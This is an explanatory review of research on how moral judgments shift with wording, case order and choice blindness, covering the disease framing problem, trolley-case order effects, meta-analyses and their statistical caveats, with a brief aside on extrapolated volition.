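# Malleability of moral judgment under framing, order effects and choice blindness

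## Terms, test cases and measures

People's judgments about right and wrong can change with how a case is presented, even when the case itself stays the same. Psychologists have documented this pattern in choices since the early 1980s and in moral judgments since the 1990s. In a typical study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about 1,400 people with graduate degrees, a third of them philosophers, to rate someone who diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone read the same description of the case, but people who saw it first gave an average rating of 3.2, while those who had just judged a more disturbing way of killing one to save five gave an average of 4.2.

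A one-point shift on the seven-point scale moves the average from the good side of neutral to the bad side. This matters because most moral philosophers treat considered moral judgments as evidence. If a theory implies that a bystander may shove a man to his death to save five others, and nearly everyone who thinks about it calmly finds this wrong, philosophers count that verdict against the theory. They assume that the verdict depends on the case. In the boxcar case, it depends partly on what was on the previous screen, which hardly anyone would give as a reason for their view.

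### Framing effects, order effects and choice blindness

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same options in different words. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) takes an example from the psychologists Petrinovich and O'Neill. People agree more readily with diverting a trolley when the question mentions saving the five than when it mentions killing the one, though they know in both versions that five will live and one will die. Some philosophers use the term more broadly, to cover the effect of any morally irrelevant difference in presentation, including order. Psychologists often reserve it for wording, and this narrower use is more convenient because wording and order can both affect the same person in the same questionnaire.

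Calling a difference "only wording" is already taking a moral position, because it assumes that the two descriptions leave out nothing morally important. For instance, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich changed the person acting from "Jim" to "you" and found that verdicts changed. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is merely a change of frame. Readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's, and these may affect what each person ought to do.

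An order effect is a change in a person's judgment of a case caused by the cases they judged before it. The wording of the case stays fixed, and only the earlier cases vary. The order of information within a single case, such as good consequences before bad ones, can also matter, but that is a separate phenomenon. If one group judges A then B and another judges B then A, a difference between the groups shows that position matters, but not which order shifted the judgments. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, therefore also asked 100 students to judge a single case each, 20 students per case, and used these judgments as the baseline.

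In choice blindness, a person answers a question, is then shown a different answer as her own, and accepts it, often defending it too. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with moral opinions, using a paper questionnaire and a trick borrowed from stage magic. A participant rated her agreement with a statement on a scale from 1 to 9. When she turned back to the page to explain her rating, her mark was where she had left it, but the statement beside it had been swapped for its opposite. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to agree strongly that it should be permitted to. The experimenter changes the participant's evidence about her own opinion while keeping the issue and the rating the same.

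### Switch, Push and Drop

Much of this research uses variants of one thought experiment, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later extended. A runaway trolley, boxcar or train is about to kill five people, and someone can save them, but one other person would die.

In Switch, the person flips a railway switch and sends the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills the one person standing there. In Push, the person shoves somebody into the trolley's path; in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, the victim is a hiker with a heavy backpack. In Drop, the person pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor, and the victim falls in front of the trolley.

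Push, Drop and Switch involve the same numbers of lives saved and lost, but people judge them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants gave Push an average rating of 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7 across both orders, where higher is worse. Drop is a useful intermediate case because nobody touches the victim, as in Switch, but the victim's body stops the trolley, as in Push. Ratings fall by about the same amount from Push to Drop as from Drop to Switch, which suggests that physical contact and the use of a person as an obstacle each affect judgments separately.

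Names and details vary between papers. Push is often called "Footbridge". Wiegmann and colleagues call Switch "Standard" and put three people on the main track. Comparing raw averages between laboratories therefore means little, and differences in rating scales add to the problem.

The best-known philosophical account of the difference between Switch and Push is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of bringing about a good result, though it would not be permissible to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Traditional versions attach four conditions:

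- the act must not be wrong in itself;
- the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect must not be what produces the good effect;
- the reason for allowing the harm must be serious enough to outweigh it.

Switch meets the third condition. The five would still have been saved if the sidetrack had been empty, so the one death is not needed to save them. Push and Drop fail the condition because the five could not be saved without the victim.

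Catholic moral theology absolutely prohibits harming an innocent person as a means. A weaker, secular version requires only a stronger justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect. The experiments deal with this comparative version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving others is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one person as a side effect of saving others. They counted "worse" as endorsement of the comparative version.

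Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine explains the trolley verdicts. John Mikhail takes the pair of reactions as proof that a principle of this kind guides ordinary moral thinking. Thomson, who had earlier defended flipping the switch, came to believe that a bystander may not do it. Alison McIntyre denies that the doctrine can explain why flipping it would be permissible. Experimenters don't have to settle this dispute to test whether the order of the cases changes people's acceptance of the doctrine along with their verdicts. They only need the doctrine to distinguish Switch from Push and Drop, which it does.

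### How researchers measure a change

In a between-subjects design, each person gets only one version, so nobody can adjust their answers to look consistent across versions. However, the experimenter can only compare group averages, not observe an individual changing her mind, and has to rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable. In a within-subjects design, the same person answers both versions. This reveals individual changes, but memory of the first answer may influence the second.

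Order experiments have to combine within-subjects and between-subjects comparisons, because each participant judges several cases and the sequence differs between participants. When a framing experiment asks each person two questions, the second answer mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of position, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured their framing effect on the first question alone. Choice blindness experiments need a within-subjects design because they compare what a person accepts now with what she wrote a few minutes ago.

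Cohen's d is the usual measure of effect size for ratings on a scale. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average. The one-point shift on Switch had a d of 0.62, so the standard deviation was roughly 1.6 points. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.62 would mean that a randomly chosen person who saw Switch second would rate it more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the other group about two times in three.

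For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an odds ratio. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did so when it came second. The odds are 24 to 76 (0.32) in the first group and 45 to 55 (0.82) in the second. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.6, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.39. Both describe the same difference, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The percentage is only about 1.9 times as high in the second group, so an odds ratio of 2.6 does not mean that 2.6 times as many people gave the same rating.

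The same paper gives an odds ratio of 0.63 for the order effect, from a regression that covers the Push and Drop pairs together. The regression codes the two orders as 1 and −1, so this figure covers only half the distance between them. Squaring it (0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40) gives the odds ratio for one order compared with the other, so the 0.63 does not mean that the effect is smaller.

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to submit, and journals to print, results that show an effect more often than results that show none. It distorts the evidence most when samples are small. With 25 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach a d of about 0.57 to pass the usual test of statistical significance; with 700 in each, about 0.1 is enough. If only significant results are published, small studies in print can therefore show only medium and large effects, whatever the true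 effect size. Wiegmann and colleagues had 25 people per order, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman had roughly 700 per order for Switch. Demaree-Cotton is right to put more weight on the larger samples when estimating the size of an effect.

### What a gap between two groups implies

Suppose that 60% of people call an action permissible when they read wording A, and 40% of a comparable group call it permissible when they read wording B. It is tempting to say that the wording matters to 20% of people. In fact 20% is only the minimum. Three quite different populations, with invented numbers out of 100, would all produce these results:

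| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible under either wording | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong under either wording | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Permissible under A only | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Permissible under B only | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| **"Permissible" when reading A** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **"Permissible" when reading B** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Verdict depends on the wording** | 20 | 60 | 100 |

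People whom the wordings push in opposite directions cancel out in the percentages. The gap equals the A-only people minus the B-only people, while the share whose verdict depends on the wording is the A-only people *plus* the B-only people. The sum can never be smaller than the difference, and the two are equal only when nobody moves against the general trend. (All this supposes groups large enough for the gap not to be a fluke of who landed in which.)

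Demaree-Cotton uses the gap to estimate how often a judgment is "determined by a frame", meaning that the person would have formed a different and incompatible belief if the frame alone had been different. In her example, 90% of participants call an action right under one frame and 20% under another, and she concludes that a randomly chosen participant has a 70% chance of holding a frame-determined belief. She assumes, as in Population 1, that no one shifts the other way. This may be nearly true for many of these experiments, but a between-subjects design cannot confirm it, so her figures are best read as minimum estimates.

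A difference in average ratings does not measure the share of people whose judgments changed. A one-point difference might come from everybody shifting a little or from a few people shifting a lot, and someone who moves from 5 to 6 has not changed her verdict.

### Reflective equilibrium and extrapolated volition

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting her judgments about cases and her general principles until they fit each other. John Rawls gave the method its standard form in 1971, and it has become the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. It begins from *considered* judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people make these judgments when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls would also discard judgments made with hesitation.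 A participant who rates Switch meets most of these conditions because she knows all the facts of the case, is calm, and has no personal stake in the outcome. However, we can't tell from an average rating whether participants were confident. Philosophers also use trolley problems in this method when they weigh one principle against another, so the experiments and the method share some of the same material.

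Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI system. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and a helper who knew the facts would act on that. For harder questions, the helper has to predict how Fred's views would develop, starting from a readout or model of his mind as it is today. That mind includes his dispositions to judge cases like Switch, and if he is like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants, some of those dispositions give different answers depending on what he has just been thinking about. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable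 and "muddle" for cases in which they contradict each other, and he wanted the system to hold back when either grew too large.

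## The same choice worded as lives saved or lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

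| | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| **"Saved" wording** | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be |
| Share choosing it | 72% | 28% |
| **"Die" wording** | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will |
| Share choosing it | 22% | 78% |

Both wordings describe the same two programmes. If 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die, and a one-in-three chance that everyone survives is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Each programme leaves 200 survivors on average. Someone who prefers the certain programme under the first wording should therefore prefer it under the second, but 72% chose it under the first and only 22% under the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. The 50-point gap means that rewording the problem would change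 the choice of at least half of such people, and the percentages are consistent with as many as 94%.

Tversky and Kahneman were studying decisions under risk, and they asked which programme people "would favor", not which was morally right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still count the answer as a moral judgment, because it is a decision about what to do with other people's lives at stake. That seems fair, but the students could not answer that the programmes were equally good. Those who saw little difference still had to pick one, and a slight influence from the wording would have been enough to decide their choice. So the reversal doesn't show that half the students gave up a firm moral conviction.

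### Two explanations

The standard explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had published two years earlier and in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. "Saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 die, so each survivor is a gain. "Die" suggests one at which everybody lives, so each death is a loss. In both directions, each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain ones.

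Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted to people's choices. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Leaving aside how people weigh probabilities, the disease problem works out like this:

- Under the "saved" wording, the certain programme is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. The risky one is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93.
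- Under the "die" wording, the certain programme is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −439. The risky one is worth two-thirds of −2.25 × 600^0.88, or about −418.

The certain programme scores higher in the first comparison and lower in the second, which matches the students' choices. The exponent produces this reversal. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Psychologists often mention loss aversion when discussing the disease problem, but it doesn't affect the choice in this calculation because it multiplies both options under the "die" wording. In prospect theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which makes a certain gain even more attractive and a certain loss even less so.

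The psychologist David Mandel offers a rival account, in which many participants are choosing sensibly. "200 people will be saved" leaves 400 people unmentioned, and in ordinary English it can mean that *at least* 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" can likewise mean that at least 400 will. On this reading, the certain programme saves 200 or more people under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second. The description of the risky programme accounts for all 600 people in every outcome, so it can't be read this way. Because the two wordings mean different things to these participants, they can reasonably choose the certain programme under the first and the risky one under the second.

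Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose to save 200 people for certain and 26% chose to let 400 die for certain. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 16. But he had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction could easily be chance (p = 0.293). In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect when the numbers were exact. They also report classroom data from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who always includes "exactly" in his materials. Of 250 students, 63% chose the certain programme under the "saved" wording and 25% under the "die" wording.

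Mandel has better evidence from another experiment, in which he asked participants how they had understood the numbers. The effect appeared among those who read them as minimums but not among those who read them as exact. But Mandel did not assign participants to these readings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman object that, if Mandel were right, the wording should influence a person's answer to the second scenario as much as her answer to the first. Their participants saw a similar scenario in the opposite wording before the second one, and their second answers were closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also expect a smaller effect among experts, who presumably know that the experimenters mean exact numbers, but the philosophers in their sample showed no smaller effect than other academics. Mandel could reply to the first objection that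 people who have just seen the opposite wording may notice that the numbers match and try to be consistent.

### What happens when nothing is left out

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to describe each programme completely, so that people read that 200 will be saved and 400 will not. Most earlier studies found that this eliminated the framing effect, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran a much larger test with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, all in gain wording or all in loss wording. DeKay also varied which parts of each outcome the descriptions mentioned. Three of his comparisons are especially useful here:

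| What people read | Chose the risky option, gain wording | Chose the risky option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard descriptions | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Complete descriptions of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| Half of each option, chosen to widen the gap | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |

Complete descriptions removed more than half of the standard effect, so the missing information matters a good deal. But about two-fifths of it remained, and "at least" readings cannot explain this part, because a complete description accounts for everybody. DeKay concludes that the ambiguity may be sufficient for a framing effect but does not seem to be necessary. (In the standard comparison, slightly more than half of his participants chose the certain option even under the loss wording. The wording shifted their choices without reversing the majority, as it had in 1981.)

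Prospect theory does not explain these results well either, because it does not specify what people infer from an incomplete description. DeKay gets the best overall fit from the simpler idea that people classify each option as good, bad or mixed, and prefer good to mixed and mixed to bad. "200 people will be saved" is purely good, "400 people will die" is purely bad, and the risky programme is mixed. To explain the effect that remains with complete descriptions, he has to add that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". He had not planned this addition, which is a reason for caution, though it also fitted the data from an earlier experiment.

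In the last row of the table, the gain wording for the disease would mention the people the certain programme saves and the chance that the risky programme saves nobody. The loss wording would mention the people who die under the certain programme and the chance that nobody dies under the risky one. Every statement is true, and the gap is three times as wide as the standard one. This isn't a pure framing effect, because readers have to guess what was left out and may guess differently. But it shows how much a writer can influence readers by choosing which true facts to mention.

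### How large the effect is across studies

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled the published experiments that described the same options by either their good outcomes or their bad ones. It included 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, drawn from 109 of the 3,613 articles screened. In between-subjects designs, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). If people split about evenly between two options overall, an effect of this size means that the share choosing a given option differs by a little over 20 percentage points between the wordings.

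The within-subjects experiments gave d = 0.67. This d uses the spread of individual changes instead of individual answers, so it is on a different scale from the between-subjects figure and doesn't show that wording matters more to people who see both versions.

McDonald and colleagues then checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect at the top, and small ones should scatter widely at the bottom, evenly on both sides of the average, forming an upside-down funnel. Few small studies had found small effects, however, and many results lay along the line where p = 0.05, a pattern unlikely to appear by chance. Journals may have rejected results that weren't statistically significant, or researchers may have adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. Egger's test, which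 measures whether less precise studies report larger effects, confirmed the imbalance.

They used a method called trim-and-fill to estimate what the average would have been without this bias. It adds imaginary results on the sparse side of the graph until the two sides match, then recalculates the average. The method added 93 results, more than a quarter of the enlarged set, and the average fell to d = 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28), which is a gap of about 10 percentage points.

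For the disease problem itself, 0.22 is probably too low. Trim-and-fill assumes that the graph is lopsided because small studies with weak results are missing, but small studies can find larger effects for other reasons, such as using stronger materials. The best check is a project that reports every result. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran the disease problem in many laboratories on this basis, and Kühberger gives the outcome as d = 0.60. That is about half the 1981 effect, which converts to a d of roughly 1.2, but nearly three times McDonald and colleagues' corrected figure. Kühberger's earlier meta-analysis with Steiger, which included many choices with no moral content, arrived at 0.52 after correction.

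*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) found the effect again in an even larger sample of 88,181 people from 47 countries, surveyed between March and May 2020. Kühberger cites another analysis, with over 100,000 people from 49 countries and an effect of about 0.61. The two samples probably overlap heavily, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

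It is harder to say how far this applies to other moral questions. McDonald and colleagues looked for moderators, which are features of a study that make the effect larger or smaller:

| Comparison | Average d | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |
| Human lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
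| Students / non-students | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

They could not test the effect of gender because too many studies did not report it. They read the table as evidence that the framing effect extends well beyond life-and-death choices. But only 25 of the effect sizes came from scenarios without lives at risk, so comparing these with the life-and-death scenarios could easily miss a real difference.

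Of the roughly 240 effect sizes in the meta-analysis, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions with, for example, a different catastrophe or number of lives, leaving only about three dozen for all other moral scenarios. If the modified versions average 0.53 and everything except the original averages 0.46, those three dozen must average around 0.3, before any correction for publication bias. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences in study size. Still, the meta-analysis is mostly evidence about the disease problem and its variants, and it gives some reason to expect a weaker effect in other moral scenarios.

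Some of the other scenarios were trolley cases with "save" and "kill" wordings, in which the outcome of each option is certain. Prospect theory's account of the disease problem depends on a choice between a certain option and a risky one, so an effect of wording on trolley cases needs another explanation.

### Incidental disgust

Psychologists have also reported that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when they feel disgusted by something unrelated to it, such as a bad smell in the room. Unlike a framing effect, this involves a change in the state of the person judging, not in the description of the case. It would be an even stranger influence than wording, and for a time researchers took it as important evidence that emotion drives moral condemnation.

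Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of only d = 0.11. The effect disappeared (d = −0.01) when they corrected for signs of publication bias. They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because in many of the experiments something other than disgust also differed between the groups. The effect was strongest when experimenters used tastes or smells. Detecting a true effect of 0.11 with 80% probability would take about 1,300 people in each group, so clear results from small studies were probably due to chance or selective reporting.

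After the same kind of correction, the framing effect was much smaller but still clearly above zero, and it has since appeared in very large samples. Other incidental influences besides disgust have held up less well than framing. The project by Klein and colleagues that confirmed the disease problem failed to replicate two other well-known effects. Exposure to a flag did not make people more conservative, and exposure to money did not make them more supportive of the existing social system.

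## The same trolley cases in two orders

The effect of order has held up much better than those of disgust, flags or money. In 1996, Petrinovich and O'Neill asked people to rate, from −5 to +5, how strongly they agreed with killing one person to save five in three cases. One was Switch. In the other two, saving five dying patients meant giving a healthy person a fatal brain scan or taking his organs. Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases. The ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. Petrinovich and O'Neill tested all three cases together and found no order effect. Wiegmann and colleagues found the drop for Switch years later, when they reanalysed each case separately.

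Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello used only Switch and Push in an experiment published in 2008. When Switch came first, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley, but only 78% did after Push. Acceptance of pushing was 46% when Push came first and 48% after Switch. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found the same drop for Switch a year later while studying something else, but did not pursue it. The philosopher Alastair Norcross noticed that most of his students approve of diverting the trolley, but far fewer do if he asks them about the organ case first.

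### Five cases, forwards and backwards

Wiegmann and colleagues noticed that, in these results, only actions that people normally approve of lost support, and only when an action that people condemn came just before. They tested this on 50 people, mostly in their early twenties, at the University of Göttingen. Everyone read about Karl, who works in a railway control centre and sees a runaway train heading for three track workers. He can save them, but one other person will die. Besides Push, Drop and Switch, there were two cases in which he steers a second train into the runaway's path. In Redirect, that train has a person inside. In Run Over, it is empty but runs over a person on the way. In the sequence Push, Drop, Redirect, Run Over, Switch, each case differs only a little from its neighbours. Half the participants worked from Push to Switch and half in reverse. They saw one case at a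 time on a computer and could not go back. They rated whether Karl should act, morally speaking, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). The table gives their average ratings and those of the students who judged a single case each.

| Case | Judged alone | Order starting with Switch | Order starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Drop | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
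| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch answered much like people who saw only one case. People who started with Push gave low ratings all the way through. As a result, 17 of 25 agreed with diverting the train when they judged it first, and 17 of 25 disagreed when they judged it last. (The paper's text twice gives 18 for both groups, but its table of percentages and its count of individual answers give 17.)

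This came about because people were more likely to keep an initial "no" than an initial "yes". Of the 25 people who started with Push, 20 disagreed with pushing, and only three of those 20 had switched to agreeing by the time they reached Switch. In the opposite order, 17 people began by agreeing, and 11 of them had switched to disagreeing by the time they reached Push.

Drop didn't quite fit the pattern the researchers had predicted. People who judged it alone were slightly against it on average, yet it still lost support when it came after Push. The researchers concluded that people's judgment of the second case can shift even if they don't approve of it, as long as they find it less bad than the first.

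The drop for Switch has a d of about 0.95, which is very large. Wiegmann and colleagues think the small steps between cases made it hard for people to see where anything important had changed. That may be right, but they didn't test this with a group that went straight from Push to Switch. With 25 people per order, the true d could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5.

Larger experiments that used only the two cases found a smaller effect. In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014), 172 online participants in Britain rated Switch 4.40 when it came first and 3.51 when it came after Push, a d of about 0.63. Push scored 2.40 when it came first and 2.45 after Switch. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) found a d of 0.60 for Switch among 162 people, and again no detectable change in Push. Both effects on Switch are close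 to the 0.62 in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's sample and the 0.60 for the wording of the disease problem.

Samples of this size would often miss a change in Push with a d below 0.4, so the results don't rule out that Switch influences Push. But in both experiments order affected Switch more than it affected Push, and the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance.

### Why a "no" might carry over

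One emotional explanation builds on the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that Push triggers automatic aversion, while Switch mostly prompts people to weigh harms and benefits. If people judge Push first, the aversion lingers and makes diverting the trolley seem worse too. If they judge Switch first, they are calm when they reach Push, but it upsets them anyway. On this account, other upsetting material should also lower ratings of Switch, and cases that upset nobody should show no order effect.

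Wiegmann and Waldmann look instead at how the death relates to the rescue. In Switch, diverting the trolley separately saves the people on the main track and kills the person on the sidetrack, so a reader can focus on either effect. In Push, the events form a single chain in which the man falls, the trolley hits him and stops, and the others live. A reader can't think about the rescue without also thinking about the killing, though they can think about the killing by itself.

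They think the order effect then comes about like this:

1. Someone who reads Push first concentrates on the path from the action to the death.
2. When she turns to Switch, she finds a similar path from the action to a death and concentrates on that.
3. Diverting the trolley now looks to her more like killing someone than like saving people, and she rates it lower.
4. If she reads Switch first, she concentrates on the rescue. Push contains no path to the rescue that avoids the death, so she can't see it in the same way, and her rating of it stays where it was.

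They compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing, which people see differently after looking at an unambiguous version of it. They add that people must rate the two cases clearly differently when judging each on its own, since otherwise the ratings have little room to shift.

People may also want to be consistent. The same number of people die and the same number are saved in Push and Switch, so anyone who has just condemned one may feel obliged to condemn the other. In its plain form, this explanation wrongly predicts that Push should gain support after Switch. Wiegmann and Waldmann credit Schwitzgebel and Cushman with a version that avoids this problem: people react more strongly to Push than to Switch, so they revise their view of Switch when the two reactions conflict. More generally, this version predicts that people will bring their judgment of the case that provokes the weaker reaction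 closer to their judgment of the other.

### Upsetting stories and pointless deaths

Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tried to upset participants without mentioning trolleys. Before judging Switch, some participants read about a brother and sister who sleep together, and others read a news report about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual girl in an online game. Switch's average rating was 4.02 on its own and 3.28 after Push, but neither story noticeably changed it. Wiegmann and Okan assumed that the stories were upsetting. Still, the result fits Landy and Goodwin's finding that unrelated disgust has little or no effect on moral judgment.

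In another experiment, the researchers changed Push so that the man's death saves nobody instead of three people. This version is presumably at least as upsetting as the original, but Switch scored 4.26 after it and 4.40 on its own, a difference that could easily be chance. A case in which a doctor kills a healthy person and gives his organs to three patients lowered the score for Switch, though by less than Push did. So a case apparently has to trade some lives for others to affect that score, which the emotional explanation gives no reason to expect.

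The pointless push is also hard for Wiegmann and Waldmann to explain. Its only path leads from the action to a death, so on their account readers should focus on the death and then do the same in Switch. They could reply that people compare the cases only when both involve a trade-off.

Wiegmann and Okan also found that people who only read Push, without rating it, rated Switch about as low as people who had rated Push first. A wish to look consistent to the experimenter does not explain the readers' ratings, because they had given no earlier answer. They may still have condemned the push silently and wanted to be consistent with that private judgment.

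Another idea is that people who condemn pushing form a principle, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and apply it to the cases that follow. If so, a principle in favour of saving lives might raise the ratings of later cases. Wiegmann and Okan asked one group of students to justify their verdict on Switch before rating the other cases. They started another group with an easy case in which Karl can save either one person or three. Neither step changed the later ratings. Perhaps no principle carries over, or people find "save the greater number" too weak to override their reaction to Push.

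### Pairs of cases that separate the explanations

Wiegmann and Waldmann designed PosPush, a positive version of Push. Three people are standing on the track, and their bodies would stop the train before it reached a fourth person further down. Someone can push the three to safety, but then the train kills the fourth. Because the rescue leads to the death, a reader has to consider the rescue to understand how the fourth person dies. The table shows the results when they paired PosPush with Switch and with Push, raised the number of people saved to 1,000, and replaced the trolleys with other dangers.

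| Case | Other case in the pair | Rating when first | Rating when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| PosPush | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Push | PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Switch, saving 1,000 | Push, saving 1,000 | 4.94 | 3.66 |
| Push, saving 1,000 | Switch, saving 1,000 | 3.08 | 3.37 |
| No trolley, death as a side effect | No trolley, death as a means | 3.87 | 3.33 |
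| No trolley, death as a means | No trolley, death as a side effect | 2.60 | 2.69 |

The pairing of Push with PosPush is the most informative. Someone who has just read about shoving a man to his death should still feel some aversion when judging PosPush, and if she wants to be consistent, she should notice that both cases kill one person to save three. Both reasons should lower approval of PosPush. It started out about as high as approval of Switch, so it could have fallen as far, but it did not fall. Wiegmann and Waldmann had predicted this because every path to the death in PosPush includes the rescue. A defender of the emotional explanation could reply that bad feelings don't spread to a case that feels good, but this adds an assumption after the fact.

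The cases with 1,000 lives at stake test the idea that the case people react to more strongly influences their judgment of the other. With so many people to save, ratings of Push moved close to the middle of the scale and ratings of Switch moved towards the top, so Switch should have started to influence Push. Instead, ratings of Switch still fell by more than a point when it followed Push, and the change in ratings of Push was not significant. This is good evidence against the idea, although Wiegmann and Waldmann inferred how sure people were from their ratings rather than asking them.

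The cases without trolleys involved a fire, a shark and poisonous gas. In one shark case, a bystander makes a loud noise that sends the shark towards another swimmer. In its counterpart, he shoots a man on the pier so that the man falls into the water and the shark eats him. Seeing a case like the shooting first lowered the ratings of cases like the noise, but not the other way round. This happened even when the two cases came from different stories. The drop, with a d of about 0.4, was smaller than for Switch.

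Their evidence that a *good* first case can raise ratings is weak. Ratings of Switch were 0.41 points higher after PosPush, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test for an increase (p = 0.07 on the ordinary two-sided test).

In a final experiment, participants rated whether each action was a clear case of killing (1) or a clear case of saving (6). Switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, while the scores for Push and PosPush did not change with order. So people see Switch differently after Push, as the theory requires. But the experiment can't show that this changes their verdict, because people who have already decided that diverting the trolley is wrong may be more willing to call it killing.

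### Teacups instead of people

Mihailov and colleagues removed most of the emotion by putting teacups in danger instead of people. In their version of Switch, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone can divert it to smash one instead. In their version of Push, someone can stop a toy truck only by throwing a cup at it. If order effects depend on emotion, they should disappear here. If they depend on causal paths, Switch should still lose support when it follows Push, but Push should not lose support when it follows Switch.

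Mihailov and colleagues asked 311 people whether the one cup should be broken, and the order of the cases affected answers to both. People supported diverting the train less after the throwing case (d = 0.45) and supported throwing a cup more after the diverting case (d = 0.27). So an order effect can occur without strong emotion, but Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory doesn't predict one in both directions. Mihailov and colleagues call this a puzzle and say it needs replicating. A wish for consistency would explain it, since hardly anyone feels strongly about teacups and people could change either answer to match the other.

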